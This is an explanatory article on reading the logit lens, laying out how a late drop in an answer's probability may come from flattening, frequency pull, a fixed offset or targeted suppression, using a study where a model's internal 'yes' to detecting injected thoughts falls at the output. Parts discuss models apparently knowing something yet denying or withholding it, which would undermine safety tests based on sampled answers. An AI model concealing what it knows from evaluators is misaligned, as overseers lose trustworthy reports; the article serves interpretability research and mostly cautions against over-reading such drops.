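# General flattening or suppression of one answer: interpreting a late drop in a language model's layer-by-layer readout

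## How an answer is read from each layer, and why a late fall is ambiguous

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and an output step then converts the last layer's result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can also apply this output step to each intermediate layer to get a provisional probability for a given answer, then plot how that probability changes from layer to layer. Often the curve climbs through the later layers, then drops in the last few. Several quite different processes can cause this drop. Researchers tend to call it suppression, which suggests that the model found the answer and something then held it back, but the curve alone does not establish that.

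### From the residual stream to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers from a lookup table. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Each block reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The stream does no processing itself, so what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information by reading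 it in and writing out its negative.

With h_ℓ for the state after layer ℓ and u_ℓ for everything that layer ℓ adds, the last state of a model with L layers is

h_L = h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + … + u_L

for any earlier layer ℓ. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model that returns below, L is 64 and each h is a list of 5,120 numbers, according to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024).

After the last layer the model first normalizes this vector. The older recipe is LayerNorm:

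LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + b

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of h, g is a learned gain, b a learned bias, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version without the mean:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

where d is the number of entries. The Qwen2.5 models use RMSNorm, as the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) records.

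In both formulas, doubling the length of the vector h also doubles RMS(h), so the output stays the same and only the direction of h matters. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes this geometrically, with every output of RMSNorm lying on a single ellipsoid around the origin whose shape depends only on the gain. A late layer therefore cannot make the model more confident just by stretching the vector. If it adds something in a new direction, the addition takes up part of a fixed length and leaves less for what earlier layers wrote.

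Next comes the unembedding, a matrix W_U that holds one vector w_v for each token v in the vocabulary. The dot product of w_v with the normalized state is the token's logit, z_v, a raw score with no upper or lower limit fixed in advance. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_k), summing over all tokens k

According to *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), models in the Qwen-2.5 family compute their output by applying RMSNorm to h_L, multiplying the result by the output matrix, and taking the softmax.

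Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. The difference between two tokens' logits is their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A single token's probability, however, depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, because the softmax denominator sums over all of them. A token can therefore lose probability while its own logit stays the same or even rises, if enough other logits rise faster.

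Since the stream is a sum, a logit is very nearly a sum as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, split it into one direct contribution from each attention head, each MLP block and the embedding. Their equation leaves the final normalization out. Putting RMSNorm back in gives

z_v = (1 / RMS(h_L)) × Σ w_v · (g ⊙ c), summing over all components' outputs c

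and the divisor in front contains every component at once. Ferrando and colleagues note that one may treat LayerNorm as a fixed linear map only so long as one holds σ constant, and the same goes for RMS here. It follows that a late component has two ways to shrink an answer's positive logit. Its own term in the sum can be negative, which is a push against that token in particular, or it can enlarge the divisor, which all 151,646 tokens in the Qwen vocabulary share.

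### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the layer-by-layer readout in a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, titled *interpreting GPT*, and named it the logit lens. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, a stream 1,600 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It uses a table W to turn tokens into vectors at the start, and the transpose of W to turn the final vector into logits. The vector after an earlier layer, such as the 12th or the 33rd, also has 1,600 entries, so it can be multiplied by the transpose too. nostalgebraist asked whether the results would make sense.

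On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the lens showed intermediate guesses that were often wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", the middle layers favoured "million", and the model finally settled on a comma. The true text has "billion". The distributions mostly moved closer to the final one over the layers, and were often near it well before the end. One exception came from a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. So the lens's early results already included large late changes, and in this example the late layers supplied the right answer.

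The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the lens works. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. It would produce the same text, but the lens would return nonsense. The post suggests two reasons why real models behave better. Additive updates make it easy for a layer to leave most of the vector unchanged, which tends to keep all layers in one coordinate system. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, so a model's last layers could still change the vector abruptly.

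Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give the definition in a form that shows exactly what the lens leaves out. In the notation above:

output logits = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + … + u_L)

lens logits at layer ℓ = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)

The lens is the model's own output formula with all later updates set to zero. At the last layer there are no later updates, so the lens reproduces the model's real output. The match is exact only if the lens includes the learned gain and bias of the final normalization. The plots in the 2020 post used the state before that step. The formula works equally well with LayerNorm or RMSNorm, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), whose models all use RMSNorm, states that the choice does not affect a lens analysis.

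At every earlier layer, the lens gives a distribution that the model never emits. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the lens's scores "pseudo-logits", meaning the prediction that would result if no further layer added anything. The later layers do add something, but they compute it from h_ℓ through their own weights, not from the lens's distribution, and may use directions in h_ℓ to which the unembedding gives little weight. This is why *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such tools to non-experts, cautions that the lens shows what information is present in a state, not what the model will say or what it uses internally. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may rank much lower by the final layer, and the later layers may depend on a fact that never ranks first at any layer.

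The 2020 post that introduced the lens described it as showing what GPT "believes" after each step. It put the word in quotation marks and warned that the lens shows only some of what is going on. Taken literally, the word suggests a mind that holds one opinion at layer 60 and voices another at layer 64, which makes a late fall look like concealment almost by definition.

### One late fall, four explanations

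*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a late fall that is hard to interpret. The researchers altered the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct during one part of a conversation, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Under the lens, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62. It fell steeply in the last two or three layers, and at the output it averaged 39.9% even with a prompt that explained how such detection could work.

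By the two formulas above, the whole fall comes from the last few updates, and from what the final normalization does once those updates are in the vector. At least four accounts of them are possible:

- Flattening: the last layers shrink all logit differences by a common factor, so that any leading token loses probability, and "yes" happened to be leading.
- Frequency pull: they shift the distribution toward tokens that are common in text generally, whatever the question was.
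- A push against the answer: they lower the logit of "yes" itself, relative to tokens that stood in a similar position.
- An artefact of the readout: the state at layer 60 was not yet in the form that the unembedding expects, and the near-certain "yes" was partly a product of reading it too soon.

The last of these is a real possibility in general, since Belrose and colleagues found that in one model the lens systematically favoured certain tokens until the very end of the network. The four can also occur together. For example, a single late layer could flatten the distribution and push against "yes" in the same update.

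Flattening alone can make an answer's probability fall sharply, even if no component treats the answer differently from its rivals. In an artificial case where one token leads each of the other 151,645 tokens in the Qwen vocabulary by 20 logits, its probability is 99.97%. Halving every difference reduces its lead to 10 logits and its probability to about 12.7%, because the competitors are individually very improbable but numerous. The order of the tokens is unchanged, so the leader still ranks first. Real distributions are much less even than this one, and most of the competition usually comes from a handful of tokens, so the example does not estimate the size of the effect in Qwen.

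Plots of probability also hide a token's log-odds against all other tokens, which are needed to judge whether a late fall reflects general flattening or suppression of that token. These log-odds are about 4.6 at 99% and about 9.2 at 99.99%. The two points almost coincide on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, but the second token has twice the lead and would keep a much higher probability if all the logits shrank by the same factor.

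It matters which account is right because a late fall is usually read as a sign of hidden knowledge. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues write that models "know" about the injections while denying them by default, and they ask why introspection is suppressed. That reading combines two claims. The first is that the state at layer 60 already contained the answer in some sense that matters, and the second is that something then acted against that answer and kept it from the output. Flattening alone does not support the second claim. If the last layers soften every confident prediction, whether it concerns chemistry, punctuation or injected thoughts, then a softened "yes" is no sign that anything was holding "yes" back. Frequency pull does not support the second claim either, because it does not depend on the question. A readout artefact undermines the first claim, because the early "yes" may then have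 been less of an answer than it looked. Of the four accounts, only a push against the answer fits both claims.

That story is plausible. *What do your logits know?* points to earlier work in which lens readouts contained facts that a model had been explicitly told not to reveal, so intermediate states can hold information that is missing from the output. But a late fall isn't necessarily evidence of withholding, and the cause matters in practice. If something pushes down "yes" in particular, then safety tests that use only sampled answers will understate what the model can detect, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn, and it makes sense to look for the responsible components and switch them off. If the fall is flattening, there are no such components to find. Undoing the flattening would raise the probability of whichever token was ahead, including on questions where that token was wrong.

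## Flattening, frequency pull, fixed offset and targeted suppression defined

A late fall is a change from one list of logits to another: from the list that the logit lens gives at an earlier layer to the list that the model outputs. Flattening, frequency pull and a push against one answer alter that list in different ways, and short formulas can separate them. The push needs splitting in two, because a model that leans away from "yes" on every question differs from one that moves away from "yes" only on certain questions. (A readout artefact is a fault in the earlier list, so it has no formula of this kind.)

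Write z(v) for the earlier logit of a token v, z′(v) for its logit at the output, and a for the answer under study.

- Flattening: z′(v) = β × z(v) for every token, with a single scale factor β between 0 and 1. A β above 1 sharpens the distribution.
- Frequency pull: z′(v) = z(v) + λ × f(v) for every token, where f(v) measures how common v is in general text and λ is positive.
- Fixed offset: z′(a) = z(a) − δ, with the same δ on every input and no change to other tokens.
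- Targeted suppression: z′(a) = z(a) − δ(x), where the size of the push depends on the input x, and identifiable components of the model cause it.

Flattening is the effect of raising a model's temperature, since β is 1 divided by the temperature. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a definition for f(v), which is the logarithm of token v's share of the training text minus the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary. This makes f positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones.

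Frequency pull usually brings the output closer to the token frequencies of general text, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. As λ grows without limit, all the probability goes to the single most common token, whereas real text contains many different tokens. Moving the output straight toward the text frequencies also requires some flattening, which means multiplying the logits by β and adding (1 − β) times the log frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia 410M, a small open model, that brought the output closer to the text frequencies by lowering common tokens and raising rare ones. They infer that this model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. The sign of λ therefore doesn't determine whether the output gets closer to the text frequencies, and a claim of frequency pull should report both the sign and the distance.

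### The constant that changes nothing

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so logits have no natural zero point and a fall in one raw logit can't be interpreted on its own. Suppose five tokens have logits of 104, 102, 100, 98 and 96, and all five are halved. The leader's logit falls by 52. The last token's logit falls by 48, yet its probability rises about fortyfold. Logits of −96, −98, −100, −102 and −104 give the same probabilities as the first list, but halving them raises the leader's logit by 48 while lowering its probability by the same amount as in the first case. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) use the same cancellation to show that flattening can be done without logits, because raising every probability to the power β and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same distribution as multiplying every logit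 by β.

The usual remedy is to centre the logits by subtracting their average over the vocabulary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to experiments that swap internal activations between runs, recommends this for anyone who tracks a single logit. Centring helps, but the average gives every token equal weight, including the many thousands that have no chance of appearing. If a late component lowers the logits of all those tokens, the centred logits of the plausible answers rise even though their raw logits haven't changed. The difference between two logits avoids this problem because any change common to both cancels.

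### The same fall produced three ways

Suppose the vocabulary has only five tokens, "yes", "no", "maybe", "the" and "cat", with centred logits 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Then P(yes) is 0.865. Halving all the logits lowers it to 0.636, and so does subtracting 1.295 from the "yes" logit alone.

A frequency pull can also give 0.636. With invented values of f (4 for "the", 1 for "no", 0 for "yes", −1 for "maybe" and −4 for "cat"), a λ of 1.062 produces this value and leaves the logit of "yes" unchanged.

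| | Before | All logits halved | "yes" lowered by 1.295 | Frequency pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(yes) | 0.865 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.636 |
| P(no) | 0.117 | 0.234 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| P(maybe) | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.043 | 0.004 |
| P(the) | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.110 |
| Log-odds, yes against no | 2 | 1 | 0.705 | 0.938 |
| Log-odds, no against maybe | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4.124 |
| Log-odds, yes against all others together | 1.855 | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
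| Rank of "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.458 | 1.000 | 0.821 | 0.899 |

A plot of P(yes) would show the same drop in all three cases. The rank of "yes" doesn't distinguish them either, and entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, rises in each. A researcher who sees P(yes) fall and entropy rise therefore can't tell from these measures which process was at work.

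The log-odds of "yes" against "no" fall in all three cases. The amounts differ, but nobody knows in advance what amount to expect, so the cases are hard to tell apart from this row alone. The row for "no" against "maybe" is more informative, because tokens that nobody suspects of being suppressed show what the late layers do in general. Halving the logits cuts these log-odds from 2 to 1. The frequency pull more than doubles them, because it favours "no", the more common word. Lowering "yes" alone leaves them at 2.

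The choice of measure matters even when the cause is known. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the logit difference between two names as its main measure for this kind of experiment. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Model components add to logits, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Log-probability, by contrast, barely changes when the probability is already near 100%. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of a Llama-2 model under competing instructions, notes that going from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log-probability by only 0.01. That paper prefers the log-odds of an answer against everything else, log(p / (1 − p)).

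This last measure shows the size of a fall. If the push is on the answer alone, the measure drops by exactly δ, which gives the 1.295 (1.855 minus 0.560). It can't identify the cause, because it is only P(yes) on another scale. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), on how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities for a related reason. Logits reveal components that demote a particular choice, while probabilities help to separate changes in the tokens of interest from trends across the whole vocabulary. The five-token example is a reason to report log-odds between bystanders as well.

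### Two rules for flattening

Flattening is a narrow hypothesis, and that makes it easy to refute. For any two tokens a and b,

z′(a) − z′(b) = β × (z(a) − z(b))

and a positive β cannot change the sign of the right-hand side. Flattening never reverses the order of two tokens. If "yes" leads "no" at layer 60 and trails it at the output, something other than flattening did at least part of the work. The converse fails: in the example, lowering "yes" by 1.295 keeps the order intact, because "yes" started 2 ahead. An unchanged order is compatible with flattening but is weak evidence for it.

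The other rule concerns which answers lose. With scale factor β, the log-probability of answer a is

log P(a) = β × z(a) − log Σ exp(β × z(k)), summing over all tokens k

Take the derivative with respect to β. The first term gives z(a). The second gives the sum of each token's logit times its current probability, so that

d log P(a) / dβ = z(a) − Σ P(k) × z(k)

The right-hand side is the answer's logit minus the probability-weighted mean logit. Mattei and Loureiro derive this expression as a step toward their results on entropy. Flattening means lowering β. A small decrease makes answers with logits above the mean less probable and those with logits below it more probable.

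In the example the weighted mean is 3.687, close to the logit of "yes" because "yes" holds most of the probability. Only "yes" has a logit above the mean, so a slight flattening lowers its probability and raises the probabilities of the other four tokens, with "cat" gaining most in relative terms. Unless every token is tied, the leading token's logit is always above the weighted mean, so flattening lowers its probability.

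The gap between z(a) and the weighted mean equals log P(a) plus the entropy H of the distribution, which follows from writing each logit as a log-probability plus a constant. An answer therefore loses probability from slight flattening exactly when its probability exceeds exp(−H). For the five tokens, that threshold is 0.633. For a distribution of 60%, 30% and 10% over three tokens, it is about 41%, so slight flattening would raise the runner-up from 30%. If such a runner-up falls late instead, flattening is not the reason.

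The rule needs care when β changes a lot, because the mean also moves. In the example, as β falls from 1 to about 0.28, P(no) rises from 0.117 to a peak of 0.261. At that point the weighted mean has fallen to 2, the logit of "no". With further flattening, P(no) falls toward 0.2, an equal one-fifth share, as β nears zero.

### What the theory of temperature scaling proves

Engineers have long corrected overconfident classifiers by multiplying their logits by a constant. Mattei and Loureiro collect and extend the mathematics of this practice, and several of their results apply directly to interpreting a late drop in the readout.

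Flattening lowers β, which should raise entropy. The derivative of entropy with respect to β is −β times the variance of the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. Variance is never negative, so entropy cannot fall as β falls. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) proves that entropy strictly rises unless all the logits are equal. A late drop without a rise in entropy therefore counts against flattening.

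A rise in entropy cannot distinguish flattening from suppression of a leading answer that stays in the lead, and neither can a rise in any other measure of uncertainty that respects majorisation. Majorisation is a stronger notion of spread, which compares running totals: the probability of the top token, the top two, the top three and so on. One distribution is more spread out than another if none of its running totals is larger. Mattei and Loureiro recall a theorem, which goes back to work by Marshall and Olkin in 1965, that lowering β always makes a distribution more spread out in this sense. Lowering only the leading answer has the same effect while it stays in the lead, because the probabilities of all the other tokens grow by one common factor, so no running total increases.

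Geometrically, flattening makes a distribution less certain by a given amount while changing it as little as possible. The size of the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the original distribution has a unique top token and gives every token some probability, the closest distribution with a given target entropy is the original with its logits multiplied by a suitable β.

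If the target is P(yes) = 0.636 rather than a given entropy, the closest distribution lowers only the "yes" logit and leaves the ratios among the other probabilities unchanged. In the example, its divergence from the original is 0.164 nats, compared with 0.242 for halving all the logits. An argument that the late layers made "the smallest change" therefore supports whichever explanation guided the choice of target.

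The new result in Mattei and Loureiro's paper is about linear adjustments to logits, z′ = Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. If such an adjustment never changes which token comes first, whatever the logits, then it must be temperature scaling, apart from a constant added to every logit. They prove this by applying the adjustment to simple lists of logits. When all the logits are zero, every token is tied, and the tokens stay tied only if all the entries of b are equal. Lists with ones in two or three places and zeros elsewhere then force W into the form required for temperature scaling.

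A fixed offset and a frequency pull are both linear recipes in which W changes nothing and the entries of b are unequal, so by the theorem each must change the winner on some possible input. An offset of 1.295 against "yes" preserves the order in the five-token example, but it puts "no" first on an input where "yes" leads "no" by only 1. Testing many inputs, especially inputs where the top two scores are close, can therefore reveal an offset that would not show up in a single example with a wide lead. The theorem covers only linear recipes, and the late layers of a transformer are not linear. They could, for instance, apply a different β to each input and keep the order every time.

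These guarantees hold for one distribution at a time. Mattei and Loureiro warn that they fail for averages over many inputs. If a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and gives "yes" 99% on half the prompts and 1% on the other half, the average for "yes" is 50%, and flattening doesn't change it. If more than half the prompts are at 99%, flattening lowers the average. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' output figure for "yes" is an average of this sort, so the order rule and the derivative rule apply to the individual trials but not to the figure. The guarantees also fail for whole texts. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token toy model in which raising the temperature at each step can lower the entropy of the complete output.

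### A push on every input or only on some

On a single prompt, a fixed offset and targeted suppression both lower "Yes" by some δ and leave everything else unchanged, so only a comparison across inputs can distinguish them. Research on prompting has several ways to estimate the part that stays constant across inputs.

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) replaces the question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Nothing in that input favours one answer over another, so any remaining preference counts as bias. The method averages the probabilities from three such inputs, one of them an empty string. The paper also found that the bias depends on the examples in the prompt, their order and the format, so "every input" in the definition of a fixed offset should mean every input within one prompt format.

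However, an empty question may not be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", they match word for word and the model leans toward "yes", so the estimated offset includes a judgement about the input. *RBCorr* (2026) instead uses real questions, with equally many correct answers of each kind. A model with no preference should give each option the same log-probability on average, so the method treats any imbalance as the offset. This assumes the model is equally good at both kinds of question. If it recognises true "no" cases more easily than true "yes" cases, the imbalance partly reflects that difference in ability.

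Offsets of this sort are common in current models, but their direction varies. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tests reasoning about probability, finds that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no". A low value for "yes" at the output could therefore reflect an ordinary standing preference. But an offset can explain a late drop only if it enters in the last layers, because one already present at layer 60 lowers the whole curve without changing its shape.

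A push can depend on the input without being a case of withholding. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three biases that earlier work found in prompts with worked examples: toward the most frequent label among the examples, toward the most recent one, and toward words that are common in training text. The last is frequency pull. The other two change with the prompt, and some component must produce them, so a push against "yes" from a run of "no" examples could meet the definition of targeted suppression. That definition covers what happens to the logits and what causes it, but not whether the model had a correct answer and withheld it.

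### An answer that falls because a rival rises

If "yes" stays at 4 in the five-token example and "no" rises from 2 to about 3.4, P(yes) again drops to 0.636, and the log-odds of "yes" against "no" drop from 2 to about 0.6. You can't tell from either number that the logit of "yes" stayed the same. Heimersheim and Nanda list this among the pitfalls of logit differences, which can change because the answer got worse or because its rival got better. They advise checking each answer separately, which requires a third token as a reference. Here "yes" still leads "maybe" by 4, whereas lowering "yes" by 1.295 would have cut that lead to 2.705. By the definitions above, a rise in "no" is not suppression of "yes", even though both produce the same curve on a plot of P(yes).

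The rival may be the same answer in another spelling. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed how strings with the same meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", split a limited amount of probability. "Yes", "yes" and " yes" with a leading space are separate tokens, so if probability shifts from "yes" to "Yes" in a late layer, the lower-case curve will fall even though the model's answer hasn't changed. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the lost probability as the total for the whole group of synonyms minus the probability of the one string counted. *RBCorr* adds the probabilities of "Yes" with and without the space.

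Adding up the probabilities of an answer's spellings is sensible, but the order rule doesn't hold for the totals. If "yes" has one spelling with logit 2 and "no" has five spellings with logit 0 each, "yes" gets 59.6% of the probability and "no" gets 40.4%. Halving the logits changes this to 35.2% for "yes" and 64.8% for "no". The answers have switched order even though no two tokens have. A reversal therefore counts against flattening only if it occurs between single tokens.

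### Suppression of a whole class of tokens

Some MLP neurons lower the logits of one coherent set of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found such neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the unembedding, which shows approximately how the neuron shifts every logit. One of these neurons acts on tokens that contain an open parenthesis, and another acts on whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

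These suppression neurons differ from other kinds in the distribution of their shifts. Most shifts are near zero and a few are large and negative, which gives the distribution heavy tails (high kurtosis) and negative skew. Neurons that promote a set of tokens have equally heavy tails but positive skew. A third kind splits the vocabulary in two, for instance by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't. In five versions of GPT2-medium trained from different random starts, promoting neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end.

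Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire much more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. They suggest that such a neuron responds when, say, a year is plausible but not certain, and that many neurons that promote or suppress years together produce a better-calibrated estimate. On this reading, part of the late suppression corrects overconfidence about one class of words rather than concealing an answer.

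A class-wide push depends on the input and comes from identifiable neurons, so it counts as targeted suppression of the class, but not of any single member. In the example, lowering the logits of both "yes" and "no" by about 3.03 again brings P(yes) to 0.636. The log-odds between the two remain at 2, while "maybe" rises from 1.6% to about 24% and overtakes "no". Researchers need to compare "yes" with both "no" and unrelated words, because they would miss the push if they used only the first comparison and mistake it for a push on "yes" alone if they used only the second.

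### The word "yes" or what it means

A push against "yes" might attach to the word, or to the claim that the word affirms in a given question. Psychologists met the same problem in questionnaires, and their solution was to ask everything in both directions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models that judge whether an action is wise. Call τ the strength of evidence that a model needs before it endorses the action, measured once with "wise" and once with the reversed question. Then

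τ(wise) = τ_d + b and τ(unwise) = τ_d − b

where τ_d is the threshold for the claim itself and b the preference for the word "No". Half the sum of the two measurements gives τ_d and half their difference gives b. Some of the models tested answered "No" either way, with "Yes" on 15–20% of the "wise" questions and mostly 9–26% of the reversed ones. Synonyms could not have revealed this: under five rewordings in the same direction, 15 or all 16 of the models went on looking cautious.

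The preference for a word also varies. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that for plain questions it favoured "no" in every combination of model and language tested, by amounts that depended on the combination. When the questions contained a negation, both the size and the direction of the preference varied. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) concluded from 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas that the bias is widespread but takes a different form in each model. It also counts the printed position of the options as an influence.

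The comparison has to use answers that mean the same thing. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put legal-text questions to five models and concluded that in English they lean toward "no", whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. But for "do you disagree" questions, the study compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose option B under neutral wording, although "no" there means option A. Llama-3.1-8B chose A in 2,915 of 3,394 neutral cases, so if it were consistent it would have answered "no" about 2,915 times, but it did so 1,390 times. If a model has no preference between "yes" and "no", its rates of "yes" under "agree" and "disagree" should sum to 100%. In Braun's counts they sum to between 120% and 130% for four of the models and to 98% for GPT-4o, which suggests that the four lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o has almost no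 lean.

The same arithmetic works on a late fall. Suppose a model is asked whether someone injected a thought, then whether its processing was left undisturbed. If the log-odds of "yes" against "no" fall over the last layers by 3 for the first question and by 1 for the second, the push against the word "yes" is the average, 2, and the push against admitting an injection is half the difference, 1. A push against the word alone would lower "yes" equally under both questions, making the model less likely to report an injection and also less likely to affirm that nothing had happened.

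## How the last layers flatten the distribution

Flattening requires some part of the model to shrink every logit difference at once. In several language models, a few neurons in the last MLP block do this. A neuron is one entry in the block's hidden layer. It adds a fixed vector of output weights to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation that depends on the input. Gurnee and colleagues, who described the neurons that suppress whole sets of tokens, also noticed some with large output weights but almost no direct effect on any particular logit. Raising the activation of these neurons changed the entropy of the output more than raising others did, so Gurnee and colleagues called them entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues worked out how they act.

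### A longer vector and a larger divisor

Write s for the final residual vector without the neuron's contribution, and n for what the neuron adds. In a model with RMSNorm, the logit of token v is

z(v) = w_v · (g ⊙ (s + n)) / RMS(s + n)

An entropy neuron writes n in directions to which the unembedding gives almost no weight. The numerator therefore stays nearly the same for every token. But n still has a length, which usually makes the whole vector longer and the divisor larger. All logits then shrink by one factor:

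β = RMS(s) / RMS(s + n)

If n is perpendicular to s and r times as long, β equals 1 / √(1 + r²). An n three-quarters as long as s gives a β of 0.8, which would lower P(yes) in the earlier five-token example from 0.865 to 0.798. To halve every logit difference, n must be about 1.73 times as long as s, so severe flattening this way leaves a final vector made up mostly of components that the unembedding discards.

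The same mechanism can also sharpen the distribution. If s already has a large component in those directions, a neuron that writes in the opposite direction shortens the vector, and β rises above 1.

Training left GPT-2 Small's unembedding with about a dozen input directions that have hardly any effect on the logits. This is surprising because the unembedding maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits, so it has ample room to give every direction some effect. Stolfo and colleagues found these directions, which they call the effective null space, using a singular value decomposition. This breaks a matrix into perpendicular input directions and gives each a number for how strongly the matrix amplifies it. The numbers drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the effective null space.

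To find candidates, Stolfo and colleagues looked for large output weights combined with a nearly uniform direct effect across the vocabulary. (The softmax cancels a uniform effect.) Training penalises large weights, so they reasoned that such a neuron must be useful in some other way. They then used two measures:

- ρ is the length of the part of the neuron's output weights that lies in the effective null space, divided by their full length. The null space is the 12 weakest directions in GPT-2 Small and the 40 weakest of 4,096 in LLaMA2 7B. A randomly oriented vector would score about 0.13 in the first model and 0.10 in the second.
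- 1 − DE/TE is the share of the neuron's effect that passes through the normalization. The total effect TE is the average absolute change in the model's loss when the neuron's activation is fixed at its mean. The direct effect DE is the same quantity with the normalization's divisor held at its original value.

Using 25,600 tokens of web text, Stolfo and colleagues measured how six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and 100 random neurons from the last layer affect the loss (the negative log-probability of the true next token). Total and direct effects were about equal for the random neurons but differed substantially for the entropy neurons, where in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect passing through the normalization, as expected under the proposed mechanism.

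Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern, in varying strength, in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The normalization accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma. A neuron in Pythia that resembles an entropy neuron may therefore affect the output mainly through some other mechanism. They suspect that training choices matter, particularly dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Of two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had a more pronounced null space.

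None of these seven models is a Qwen model, but LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, as Qwen does, so the mechanism does not depend on the older LayerNorm. Measurements are still needed to tell whether the mechanism accounts for much of the late change in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

### Flattening that depends on the input

Entropy neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge against confident errors. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the mean on ordinary text. The model then did slightly better on tokens that it had predicted correctly and much worse on some that it had gotten wrong with high confidence. After "Mes", for example, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability, and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B behaved similarly.

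Neuron 2378 is especially active when text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages repeated twice, and the model predicted the second copy with high confidence. Holding the neuron at its average level from the first copy cut the entropy of these predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had more than tripled the entropy where its effect was largest. On natural text with a repeated run of six tokens, the cut was up to 20%. Two of the other five entropy neurons slightly lowered the entropy, which shows that sharpening through the divisor happens in practice.

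Neuron 2378's activation depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current text and predict what followed it. The activation averaged about 9 in the second copy of a repeated text. It fell to about 4 when the researchers forced the most important induction head to attend only to the first token. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation stayed at about 8. That average contains no information about which token comes next, so the neuron appears to respond mainly to the repetition itself.

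Flattening acts uniformly across tokens, but its strength can vary between inputs. If one kind of prompt triggered a flattening neuron and a control prompt did not, a confident "yes" would fall in the last layers only on the first kind, even though the neuron does not target "yes". This dependence on the input meets one part of the definition of targeted suppression, but a researcher still has to show that other tokens on the same input did not lose their leads in proportion.

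### Where a pull toward common words comes from

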